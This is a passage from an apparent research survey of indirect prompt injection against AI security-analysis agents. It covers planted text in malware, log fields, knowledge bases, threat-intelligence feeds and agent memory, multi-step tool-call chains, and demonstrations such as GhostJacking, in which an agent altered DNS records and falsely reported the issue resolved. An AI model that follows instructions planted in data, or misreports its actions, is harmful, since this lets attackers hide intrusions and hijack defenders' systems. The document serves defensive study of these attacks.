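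Seymour, who works at Salesforce, catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM, then tested whether text in each one reached the agents built on it and changed their behaviour. The possible effects were suppressed detections, decoy investigations, agents unable to reach any conclusion, and tool calls chosen by the attacker. Seymour also compared defences that work with ones that only seem to.

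This is the right experiment because it covers the steps that a benchmark skips, but the abstract of the DEF CON poster gives no results. Neaves's character counts are among the few public measurements of how much text a real log field will hold, and they cover only the recording step.

### Scripts and malware handed over for analysis

Text planted in a suspicious file avoids most of these losses, because analysts want the model to read as much of the file as possible and a file has room for far more text than a username. The attacker can also choose where to put the text, for instance in a script comment, which doesn't affect how the script runs.

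Some text reaches a model by both routes. Windows can log scripts written in PowerShell, its scripting language, including their comments. Nakajima (2026), in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, describes how the security company Sygnia tested such comments on an AI that writes summaries for a SOC. The script downloaded a well-known password-stealing tool. In its comments, Sygnia presented the situation as an authorised security exercise and asked for a summary that ignored the obvious signs of an attack. Sygnia also told the model that the analyst would see the raw log next to the summary, perhaps to make the omission seem harmless.

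Sygnia reported that this manipulated the summaries. Nakajima does not give the number of attempts or name the product, so the test is best read as another demonstration, not as a measure of the success rate.

The first publicly documented malware of this type was much less convincing. In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many security products. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the program, which its author apparently named Skynet, contained text telling a model to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had found no malware.

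Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the instruction and continued their analysis. The researchers thought the instruction was badly written, and the program looked unfinished. It collected files such as a private log-in key but only printed them to the screen, and it set up resources it never used. The failure is weak evidence about how better-written attacks would perform, and both models are now old.

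Gaslight, a program for stealing data from Macs, was a more serious attempt. SentinelOne's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a working backdoor that can run an attacker's commands and copy browser data and the file where macOS stores passwords. SentinelOne attributes the program with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The program also contains a 3.5-kilobyte block of text with 38 fake system messages for a language model to read.

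Some of the messages report expired credentials, full disks, memory shortages and repeated failures, and others warn of injection vulnerabilities. According to SentinelOne, Gaslight's messages are meant to make the model abandon its analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue. Skynet's author, by contrast, wanted the model to give a false verdict.

Gaslight's text imitates the markers that an automated analysis system puts around untrusted data, so the model may treat the sample as finished and the error messages as output from its own software. A false report of a full disk is also less conspicuous than an order to ignore all instructions, because agents routinely encounter real errors. However, the attacker has to guess the format, and a system with different markers may be harder to fool.

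### Attacks that try to provoke a refusal

Other malware authors have tried to turn a model's safety training against the defender. In August 2026, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reported on a malicious script containing a fake request about nuclear weapons. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), which gave the technique its name, explained that a model will rightly refuse to help with a nuclear weapon, but that the refusal could help the attacker. According to BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), the request was in a comment and had no role in running the script. The script was meant to download MATCHBOIL, a program that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used before to load other malware.

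This could work in two ways. The model might mistake the comment for a request from the analyst and refuse it, or a guardrail might detect the weapons text and block the entire input before the model answers. In the second case, even a model that perfectly distinguishes data from instructions would not help, because it would never analyse the script.

If the surrounding software treats a missing answer as "nothing found", the malware passes, but if it sends the file to a person, the attacker has drawn attention to it. BugsToday sensibly recommends that a refusal always trigger escalation, though attackers could exploit that rule by planting such text in many worthless files to use up analysts' time.

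The Hades malware campaign used the same idea a few months earlier. Ferreira (2026), in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, describes text about biological and nuclear weapons that was meant to stop a scan before it reached the malicious code. According to SentinelOne, Hades spread through the software supply chain, in code that developers install from others. SentinelOne also reports that leaked code from another malware program, Shai-Hulud, contained a special string intended to stop Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from analysing it.

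### Whether real attacks have worked

Attackers are clearly interested in indirect injection. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) uses the term "AI-analysis evasion" for the techniques that malware authors are developing to obstruct automated AI analysis. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are building indirect injection tools to use against AI agents. Gaslight and GuardBreaker show that state-aligned groups are interested too.

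Evidence of success is much weaker. Skynet's instruction failed in the only tests that Check Point Research reported. SentinelOne describes what Gaslight's messages are for, but reports no test of them against a model. BugsToday notes that public reporting on GuardBreaker does not name any model or security product it bypassed. In Ferreira's headline, Hades "tricks" AI scanners, but SentinelOne says only that Hades's opening text was meant to pollute AI-assisted analysis.

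Gaslight went undetected at first, but probably not because of its fake error messages. When SentinelOne published its report, none of the static engines on VirusTotal recognised the sample. By the time of Moonlock's *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis*, 29 security vendors recognised it. Static engines examine a file without running it, mostly by looking for known patterns, and fake error messages would not affect that. The messages may have made the malware easier to detect later, because a long and unusual block of text is a good pattern to search for.

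The public record probably understates the number of successful attacks. Researchers know about these samples because someone analysed them properly. If an injected instruction had led a model to close a case, the defender might never have looked at the file again.

All of these real cases also involve files. Researchers carried out the attacks through log fields, including the one that fed poisoned logs to Google's Gemini Cloud Assist. Attackers may not have tried log fields yet, or defenders may not have noticed. Defenders could search their SIEM for past attempts, since any planted text that reached it stays there until the record expires.

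## How planted text gets retrieved from log stores and knowledge bases

A SIEM can hold billions of records, and a SOC's written procedures and old tickets can run to thousands of pages. An assistant can pass only a small part of this to its model. It often selects logs with a database query that filters by time and field, as when an analyst asks for the morning's blocked requests. It searches prose, and in some designs logs too, by similarity of meaning. An attacker can influence a similarity search through the wording of the planted text.

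### How similarity search selects text

The software first splits each document into chunks, such as a paragraph of a procedure or a few log lines. An embedding model, which is a neural network that turns text into numbers, converts each chunk into a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When the analyst asks a question, the same model converts the question $q$ into a vector, and the software compares it with the vector of each chunk $d$ by cosine similarity:

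$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\| \, \|d\|}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system adds the $k$ chunks with the highest scores to the context. Some systems also set a minimum score or combine this search with a keyword search.

Real embedding vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers with no obvious individual meaning. Suppose instead that a vector has only three numbers, which measure how much a text concerns web attacks, log-ins and maintenance. If an analyst asks about web attacks and suspicious log-ins overnight, the question's vector is (1, 1, 0).

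| Log entry | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Planted entry that mentions web attacks and log-ins | (2, 2, 1) | 0.94 |
| Blocked request for a private file | (4, 0, 1) | 0.69 |
| Forty failed log-ins to an administrator account | (0, 3, 1) | 0.67 |
| Completed backup | (0, 1, 4) | 0.17 |

If $k$ is 2, the search would normally return the blocked request and the failed log-ins. The planted entry outscores both because it mentions both topics in the question, while each genuine record covers only one. It ranks first and displaces the failed log-ins, so the model cannot report them even if it ignores the instruction in the planted entry.

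### Retrieval and compliance

Apart from such displacement, an instruction already in the store has to pass two steps:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{complied} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

These are the last two factors of the longer product for a logging pipeline. If either is zero, the product is zero, so a success rate of zero is hard to interpret. The model may have received the instruction and not followed it, or the search may never have returned it. If the search never returned it, the model may have no resistance to the instruction, and the attacker might only need to reword the text so that the search finds it. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) describes an evaluation that computes retrieval results separately to distinguish the two failures.

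Many tests skip retrieval by putting the attacker's text directly into the context. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on 11 standard document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted one text with a generic instruction to give a fixed answer, and it never appeared among the top five results. Copying the question into the planted text helped somewhat, though on one collection the text still reached the top five only about 20% of the time.

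Adding a short string optimised for the question largely removed the barrier to retrieval. On seven collections, five to ten tokens were enough for nearly perfect retrieval, and creating the string cost as little as $0.21 per question. A string that short could fit in many log fields. However, the attacker has to guess the question and have access to a suitable embedding model. Strings made with one small Qwen model reached the top five only 10% of the time on an OpenAI model, while strings made with the OpenAI model averaged 74% across the models tested.

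The attack tended to fail when more of the genuine documents closely matched the question, but the size of the collection made no visible difference. In the MS MARCO collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. None of the collections contained security logs, but the finding probably applies to them too. A question about password resets may match hundreds of old tickets, while a question about a domain name that first appeared this morning may match only the attacker's text.

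An attacker can also plant several texts. *TRIS* (2026) summarises PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack in which one part of each planted document was written for the search and another for the model. With five planted documents per question, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### The Blind Sentinel study

In *The blind sentinel*, the Emerging Evaluations Project measured both factors on an assistant that summarises security logs. The first version of the evaluation recorded only successful attacks, so nobody could tell why some success rates were zero. The second version also recorded whether the search had returned the planted log.

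The project tested five small open models that an organisation can run on its own hardware. The planted text sat in the user-agent field and was meant to get an attacker's email address into the summary as the contact for further investigation. A run counted as a breach if the address appeared in the summary. Each batch had 10, 50 or 100 logs and contained a plain planted log, one disguised with terms from the analyst's question, or several repeated ones. Each model ran 50 times in each of these nine conditions, for a total of 2,250 runs, and 362 of them (16.1%) were breaches.

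| Logs in the batch | One plain planted log | One disguised planted log | Repeated planted logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 55.6% | 13.6% |
| 50 | 0% (always retrieved) | 0% (never retrieved) | 14.0% |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 0% (always retrieved) | 1.2% |

The four zeros have two causes. In two conditions, the search never returned the planted log, so those zeros are not evidence about the models. In the other two, all five models received the planted log every time, and none put the address in its summary.

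About nine in ten breaches came from the batches of ten logs, so the overall 16.1% depends heavily on how many conditions used small batches. Such batches are common enough to matter, since a small company may log little overnight and an analyst who filters for one server may have only a few records.

Whether large batches protect the SOC is less clear. The search found the plain log among 50 logs but not among 100, and the disguised log among 100 but not among 50. Every run used the same question, and a similarity search normally returns the same result for the same question and logs, so the 250 runs in each condition probably all tested a single search result. They are good evidence of how these models responded to that result, but weak evidence of how often searches would retrieve planted logs in general.

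Repeating the planted text did not reliably help the attacker. It cut the success rate from 60.4% to 13.6% in batches of ten, perhaps because the models treated repeated text as noise. In batches of 50, it raised the rate from zero to 14.0%, mostly because Mistral 7B followed the instruction in 44% of its runs.

Across all conditions, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had the highest average rates, at about 26% each. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 13.8%, Gemma 2 9B 11.8% and Phi-3 Mini 2.4%. The project warns against choosing a model on its low rate alone, because a model that ignores an attacker's instructions may also be worse at following the analyst's.

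These models are small and old by late 2026, and the prompt included no warning that logs might contain instructions. The project's one question was also deliberately worded to be close in meaning to the planted text, which favoured the attacker. A breach did not necessarily hide the intrusion. One summary from Mistral 7B still described a critical anomaly, but with an instruction for the analyst to report it to the attacker's address. A rule based only on the presence of the address could also count a summary as a breach when it quoted the address as suspicious.

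### Who can write to longer-lived stores

Many SOC assistants also search material that people keep much longer than logs. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a support agent that cites runbooks (written procedures for handling a problem) and similar past tickets as evidence for its conclusions. An attacker who changes one of these sources can influence many later investigations.

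| Store | Who can write to it | How long a false entry can last |
|---|---|---|
| Runbooks and wiki pages | Staff with editing rights, or an intruder using their accounts | Until someone notices and corrects the page |
| Past tickets | Staff, and often customers or anyone who can email the help desk | As long as the organisation keeps old tickets |
| Threat-intelligence feeds and reports | Security companies, volunteers and, for public sources, almost anyone | Until the publisher withdraws it and every subscriber deletes its copy |
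| Agent memory | Analysts who give feedback, and the agent itself after reading outside text | Until someone deletes it or the memory system overwrites it |

*AgentRedBench* (2026) examines the gap between the people who can write to a system and the agent that reads it, in places such as tickets, wiki pages and issue trackers. Tickets are especially useful to an outsider, who may be able to create one without breaking into anything. The outsider could report a fake problem with a fake solution, then wait for the assistant to find the ticket during a similar incident.

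Elastic's *AI Assistant Knowledge Base* describes settings that can extend the effect of planted text. An entry can be private to one user or global, affecting every user in the same workspace. Marking an entry as "required knowledge" adds it to the context of every message, so an attacker who alters it doesn't need a similarity search to retrieve it. Elastic's *Use AI Assistant's Knowledge Base to improve response quality* suggests importing Slack channels about ongoing incidents. That would give the assistant useful background, but anyone able to post in those channels could then add text to the knowledge base.

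Some stores are less open. *Diviner* (2026) describes a system for investigating faults in large computer networks. The system adds only reviewed incidents to its history and publishes that history in numbered versions, so its operators could presumably return to one from before a false entry. Review takes time, though, and during a fast-moving attack the SOC may want its assistant to use notes from the past hour.

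The delay between planting text and its effect makes these attacks hard to trace. In a case study from *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), an attacker compromised a website that a user trusted. An application called Quivr copied the page into a knowledge base and, days later, gave the user manipulated answers. The investigator traced a manipulated answer to the knowledge base, then had to find the separate operation that had put the text there. A SOC that keeps only the assistant's recent conversations might never find that operation.

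### False facts and planted instructions

An attacker can plant an instruction to make the model do something the analyst did not ask for, or a false fact so that the model does the requested task from a wrong premise. For example, an intruder could edit a wiki page to say that repeated log-ins from a certain address come from the company's own vulnerability scanner. When an analyst asks about those log-ins, the assistant retrieves the page and reasonably concludes that they are harmless.

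Separating instructions from data would not stop this attack, because the assistant is supposed to use the page as data. In the formula above, compliance now means that the model treats the claim as true, which depends on whether it has anything to check the claim against.

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested this with an agent that looks for ways to exploit software flaws. The agent could search 8,651 security write-ups, to which the researchers added one false write-up at a time. Each took 30 to 60 minutes to create and contained a claim meant to mislead the agent, such as that a protection in the software made the flaw impossible to exploit.

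Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claim every time for three well-documented flaws, including Log4Shell from 2021. It accepted the claim every time for seven flaws that became public after its training data ended, including flaws in Microsoft SharePoint and the encryption library OpenSSL. An earlier Claude model had accepted the claim for another recent flaw, in the database Redis, but Opus 4.6 rejected it because it had more knowledge of how Redis worked.

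Park and colleagues attribute this to the evidence available to the agent. If source code in the context contradicts a claim, the agent can reject the claim. If the code doesn't settle the matter, the outcome depends on what the model learned in training. For claims about how software behaves when it runs, the agent may have neither kind of evidence. It could test the software or check its exact version, but none of the tested agents tried.

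The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully test it. Park and colleagues sorted the real flaws into these categories partly by whether the agent had accepted the claim, so the categories were bound to fit the results to some extent. They also list one training challenge as depending on runtime behaviour, yet report that the agent rejected the false write-up for it in a full test because local code contradicted it. In some tests, they removed correct write-ups so that the false one had no competition.

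When the researchers changed the prompt to tell the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it could not, acceptance fell from 100% to about zero on five challenges. In those cases, the agent could fall back on source code. When an analyst asks about a flaw disclosed that morning, the assistant may have nothing to fall back on, and the best it could do is say that it doesn't know.

### Poisoned threat intelligence

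Threat intelligence consists of reports and lists about attackers, including the addresses, domain names and files they use. SOCs share it because one organisation's incident can help another detect the same attacker. But *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) points out that if someone reports a harmless value as a sign of attack, every organisation that blocks it gets false detections.

An attacker can also plant text that describes their infrastructure as benign before they use it. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, wrote a fake blog post about a domain that an imaginary attacker planned to use for malware. The post said that the domain belonged to a legitimate browser extension and recommended suppressing alerts about it. No genuine document mentioned the domain, because the attack had not happened yet. When the researchers asked their assistant about the domain, the post was the top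 result, with a similarity of 0.84, and the assistant called the domain benign.

The recommendation to suppress alerts falls between a false fact and a planted instruction. Genuine reports often contain such advice for human readers, so a filter that removed all advice would make those reports much less useful.

Jia and colleagues also planted false excerpts in a collection of about 300, ten for each of five questions about known hacking groups. For one question about Scattered Spider, the search returned only false excerpts, although the group is widely documented. Their proposed defence scores each document by how much other documents support it. With this defence, the assistant declined to answer the Scattered Spider question and answered the other four correctly. It also changed its answer about the new domain from "benign" to "unknown". The top-ranked document for that query was now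 legitimate, but its similarity score was only 0.68.

The researchers call these tests illustrative, and five questions are too few to give a success rate. The score also has a drawback, because the first genuine report of a new attack, like planted text, has no support from other documents. Jia and colleagues did not measure how often their method would rank such reports lower.

### Agent memory

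Memory is the only store that the assistant writes to itself. For example, Microsoft's phishing agent saves lessons from analysts. Microsoft's *Phishing Triage Agent* lists the same permissions for viewing the agent's results and for teaching it, so a stolen account that can do one can probably do the other. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* describes a newer agent that can also learn from feedback on some types of alert.

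Many memory systems can save text without feedback from an analyst. The agent may save whatever seems useful from a document or tool result and lose track of who wrote it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, using 3,240 cases on two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the same model. The attacker's text got into OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases and Hermes's in 67%. Once there, it influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying these averages gives an overall success rate of roughly 6% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

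Hermes and OpenClaw used the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. Hermes saves to memory more readily and puts its memory into the context at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model triggers a search. Hermes's approach resembles Elastic's "required knowledge" setting because planted text doesn't have to match the user's question to enter the context.

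False claims presented as ordinary background information also entered OpenClaw's memory much less often than Hermes's, in 8% of cases compared with 65%. Filters had more trouble detecting attacks that looked like normal facts or records of past work. The best filter, PromptArmor, detected only 43% of these, compared with 84% of attacks that contained recognisable commands or repetition. *MemMorph* (2026) uses the harder-to-detect kind, in the form of invented incident reports written for a database of lessons learnt. The reports make a safe tool look harmful so that an agent will choose a risky one.

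In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single planted instruction through later tasks in five memory systems. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna and worked on office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The results below are for unoptimised instructions over sequences of 3 to 35 tasks.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed when retrieved | Later tasks affected |
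|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, as in the two-factor formula. Graphiti and Mem0 have the same final rate for different reasons. Graphiti almost always stored the instruction but often failed to return it, because its search returns short facts that may omit the instruction. Mem0 often dropped the instruction when it extracted facts from the session, and the agent was less likely to follow what remained.

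Optimising the planted text for each memory system raised the share of later tasks it affected to 44% for A-MEM and 46% for Letta. With Letta, most of the increase came from higher compliance, which rose from 24% to 64%, rather than from better retrieval.

How long the effect lasts depends on what else the memory contains. In longer sequences that mixed different kinds of task, Letta's rate stayed at around 15% for more than 30 tasks after the attack, while the other systems' rates fell. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, Letta's rate dropped to zero and Memora's was 5% per task, though 45% of Memora's sequences still had at least one affected task. A busy SOC might therefore see the effect only occasionally, which would make it harder to notice.

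These rates are well below those of one earlier attack. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), that attack's developers reported that it got text into memory more than 95% of the time and succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets, but largely under idealised conditions.

Companies have already tried to poison the memory of AI assistants in live products. Microsoft found "Summarize with AI" buttons containing promotional prompts meant to stay in the assistant's memory. One was an instruction to remember a security vendor as an authoritative source on security topics. If that worked on a SOC assistant, it could affect which threat reports the assistant relied on.

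Deleting the original entry may not remove the planted instruction. In all five systems that Yang and colleagues tested, the attacker's text sometimes spread to other entries, for instance when an agent followed the instruction and saved a record of what it had done. These entries can make the instruction look like established practice, and a team searching for the attacker's exact words could miss them.

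## Multi-stage attacks through chained tool calls and several agents

An instruction hidden in a log store or an agent's memory can cause harm over several steps. It can change what the agent looks up next, and that result can contain more of the attacker's text.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model processes its context and writes a tool call, such as a SIEM search. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the context, and the model generates its next output from the updated context. *AttriGuard* (2026) formalizes this loop as continuing for as long as the model's output contains a tool call. An output without one is either an answer or a question for the user, and the agent then waits.

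If $H_t$ is the context at step $t$, $A_t$ is what the model writes and $O_t$ is the result of its tool calls, the next context is

$$H_{t+1} = (H_t, A_t, O_t).$$

In this simple version, the context keeps every result, so text in one result can affect every later decision. Suppose an agent investigates the blocked web request from the earlier example. It searches the SIEM for other requests from the same address, visits a domain that one of them mentions and opens an old ticket about that domain. An outsider may have written the user-agent string in the search results, the page at the domain and the ticket. A filter that checks only the original alert would miss all three.

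Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested whether it matters which tool result contains the attacker's text. An agent running GPT-4o-mini worked on 20 office tasks, such as scheduling and file retrieval, each of which took three tool calls. Rashidi ran each task three times, planting an instruction in the result of a different call each time.

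| Result with the planted text | Agent followed it | Agent reached it but did not follow it | Agent finished first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The success rate fell from 60% when the injected text was in the first tool result to zero when it was in the fourth, mostly because the agent finished before reaching the text. When the agent did reach it, it followed the instruction in 12 of 18 cases at the first result and 4 of 7 at the second, but these numbers are too small to show a real difference. No task required a fourth tool call, so injections in the last two positions were unlikely to succeed.

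A SOC investigation is less favourable to the defender because its first search often returns logs, which can contain text written by an outsider, and it may need far more than three calls. The outcome also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the instruction at any position, partly because it resisted and partly because it called fewer tools.

### How the steps multiply

Suppose an outsider plants a log entry telling the agent to open a web page, and the page tells it to run a command. The agent has a 90% chance of reading the entry, an 80% chance of then opening the page and a 50% chance of then running the command. The whole attack succeeds with probability

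$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.36.$$

As in the earlier products, each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that the steps before it worked, so multiplying average rates from separate tests can give a misleading result. A model that has just followed one planted instruction may be more likely than usual to follow another.

A defender can stop the attack by blocking any one step. Cutting the chance of opening the page from 80% to 10% lowers the attack's overall chance of success from 36% to 4.5%, even if nothing else changes. Repetition also helps the attacker, since five independent attempts at 36% would produce at least one success 89% of the time. In practice, though, attempts with the same wording against the same model will probably succeed or fail together more often than independent attempts would.

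Extra steps make an attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker may have good reasons to add them. A short log field can't fit a long set of instructions, but it can fit a link to a web page that contains them. The attacker can also rewrite the page after planting the log entry. If the agent opens the page, the attacker's server records the visit, which shows an outside attacker that something is reading the logs and following instructions in them. Each step can also look like ordinary work.

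### Steps that look like ordinary work

*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which at least two linked steps advance the attacker's goal while the agent carries on with the user's task. In one test without an attack, an agent that handles refunds issued two refunds and noted that another order had already received one. In the attacked run, the response to the first refund included a false note that the payment processor had returned the other order's earlier refund. The agent checked the order, the amount and the payee against genuine records. It then paid out $3,612.59, three steps after the note entered its context, and listed the payment in an otherwise complete report.

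The agent's checks all passed because those details were true. The only false claim was about whether the earlier refund had arrived, and none of the checks settled that. A SOC agent could run into the same problem after blocking an address. An attacker might plant a log entry that falsely records the block as failed, leading the agent to disconnect the organization's own server instead.

Liu and colleagues confirmed 240 such attacks on Claude Code and 239 on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, across eight kinds of workflow. The researchers kept only the attacks that worked, so these figures are not success rates. The results show that an attacker can write everything in advance and still steer an agent through several steps.

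The agent may also trust a result more if it requested that result itself. Nakajima lists this as a key factor in his attacks on a forensic agent, in which the attacker gets the agent to start a small subtask, then delivers the real instruction in that subtask's result. Because the agent opened the result to find guidance, an instruction there can look like that guidance.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer a possible explanation for why prompt injection works. Chat software labels each part of the context as coming from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool. The researchers trained classifiers to read these labels from a model's internal activity, then tested them on text whose style did not match its label. Style affected the results more than the label did. Text that sounded like the model's own reasoning received an average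 score of 85% as reasoning, even when it was labelled as the user's.

When an agent summarised a web page containing a fake user command to upload a file of secrets, most models followed the command in 0–2% of attempts. Adding forged reasoning in the model's own style raised this to 56–70%. In 1,000 data-theft attempts using more ordinary injections, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers detected the least confusion to 70% where they detected the most.

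This makes Nakajima's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. Ye and colleagues varied how the text sounded, not whether the agent had looked for it, and an agent has in some sense requested every tool result. A proper test, which Nakajima's slides don't include, would put the same instruction in the original evidence and in a file that the agent opens later, then compare the success rates.

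### Nakajima's forensic agent

Nakajima, who works on incident response at the Japanese IT company NTT DATA, presented his study at Black Hat Asia in 2026. His agent investigated computers by connecting through MCP to Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from many machines and can also run commands on them. The attacker already controlled the Windows machine under investigation, which had a network connection to Linux systems. The demonstrations used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, because investigators may not want to send sensitive evidence to an outside provider.

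MCP returns tool results in JSON, which uses brackets and quotation marks to separate fields of data. Software that handles JSON correctly can keep planted text inside its field, but the model has to infer where the field ends, so the format may hinder injection less than people often assume. Nakajima planted text that imitated the end of one field and the start of another, so that the instruction after it would seem to stand outside the evidence.

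In one investigation, the planted text was in the settings of a scheduled task. Windows runs these tasks at set times, and malware often uses them to survive a restart. In another, the text was in a header that a web server returned when the agent looked up a suspicious connection, so the attacker could add text after the investigation had begun, from a server outside the defender's network.

Nakajima first used the text to hide evidence, and the agent reported that it had found no threat. He then used it to misdirect the investigation, and the agent described a legitimate update task for Microsoft's Edge browser as suspicious and made up reasons. An analyst might spend hours on the wrong program, or remove it and close the case.

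The remaining attacks used Velociraptor against its owner and needed more than one stage. The scheduled task now contained only a request to open a note on the same machine for the investigation. Forensic agents routinely open files, and the note contained the next instruction. Nakajima reports that the agent was more likely to recognise an injection if the attacker directly ordered it to run a program than if routine steps led it to run one.

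In his demonstration, the agent started a program that gave the attacker remote control of the Windows machine with Velociraptor's higher privileges. It also listed the machines connected to Velociraptor, found one running Linux and ran the attacker's program there. Finally, it passed sensitive information to the attacker through a Velociraptor feature that sends data to an AI service. The demonstration assumed that the agent had administrator access. A more restricted role would have blocked these three outcomes, but not the hidden evidence or the false lead.

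Nakajima measured success rates only for hiding evidence. He gave four models four versions of the analyst's request and ran each combination 50 times, for 800 trials.

| Analyst's request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed JSON answer | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B: concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| C: brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
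| D: casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

The attack worked in 381 of the 800 trials (48%), but the success rate varied widely. With Qwen3-235B, it ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the analyst's request. The rate did not rise steadily as the requests became more casual, since it was lower with request D than with request C on three of the four models.

According to the slides, strict JSON output cut the attack success rate to about 0% for all models, but their table shows 12% for gpt-oss-120B (6 of 50 trials). No attack succeeded against the other models with request A, although zero successes in 50 trials is still compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

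The JSON format may not account for all of the improvement either. Request A listed persistence, elevated privileges and odd file paths as things to look for, while D only included a general question about whether anything looked suspicious. A also included a sample answer that marked the machine as suspicious, with a confidence of 0.85 and a list of reasons. A model that relied on this sample would resist an attack meant to hide evidence, but might also raise false alarms about clean machines. The slides give no results for a clean machine, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

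Nakajima gives no success rates for the attacks that used the note. These attacks show that each step can work, but not how likely the whole chain is to succeed.

### GhostJacking

Tenet, an Israeli security start-up, demonstrated attacks of this kind on agents connected to three widely used services. It presented them at DEF CON on 9 August 2026 under the name GhostJacking. The agents were mostly coding assistants, but at least one of their tasks, reviewing blocked web requests, is ordinary SOC work.

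That task involved Cloudflare, whose firewall sits in front of many companies' websites. Tenet sent a request that the firewall blocked and logged, with a user-agent field written to look like output from a security scanner. According to SC Media, the coding agent Cursor could read the logs through one MCP connection and change Cloudflare's settings through another. When Cursor read the log, it changed the company's DNS records to fix the supposed problem. These records control where a domain's web traffic and email go, so both could be sent to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* adds that the agent then reported the issue as resolved.

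One planted text was enough because the same agent could read the log and change the DNS records.

Datadog and Sentry collect logs and error reports, including some from code that runs in website visitors' browsers. That code needs a key to submit reports, so anyone who inspects the website may be able to find the key. Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. In the Datadog attack, Tenet used a key to submit a fake urgent alert that proposed a diagnostic step. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's software, which stole cloud credentials.

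The Sentry attack passed through two agents. Sentry's agent, Seer, analysed a fake error report and adopted the attacker's fix as its own finding. When a coding agent queried Sentry about the error, it received Seer's analysis as advice from a trusted service and ran the attacker's code.

Tenet had attacked Sentry in June without going through Seer. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that the fake error's formatting made it look identical to Sentry's own template. Such imitation should work if models judge a text's source by its style, as Ye and colleagues found.

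Tenet says the Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Neither SC Media nor SecurityWeek gives the number of trials. If Tenet ran only ten, the true rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 98%.

A public competition produced much lower success rates. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and the rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Sonnet 4.5, from the same family as the model that Tenet attacked, succeeded 1.0% of the time.

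The gap is smaller than it looks because the two rates have different denominators. The competition counted every failed attempt made while developing a working attack, while Tenet's figure is for an attack Tenet had already developed. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. Their scenarios also gave the agent only one turn after the injection, and most required the agent to conceal the attack from the user.

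An attacker who can practise in private will therefore get closer to Tenet's rate than to the competition's. Tenet also automated some of this practice in a lab test by having one AI session write attacks against another. Each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept.

All of these were controlled demonstrations by Tenet Security, which sells protection against such attacks. *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported the company's launch less than two months before the talk. PointGuard AI, another security vendor, reports no confirmed exploitation in real deployments in *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*.

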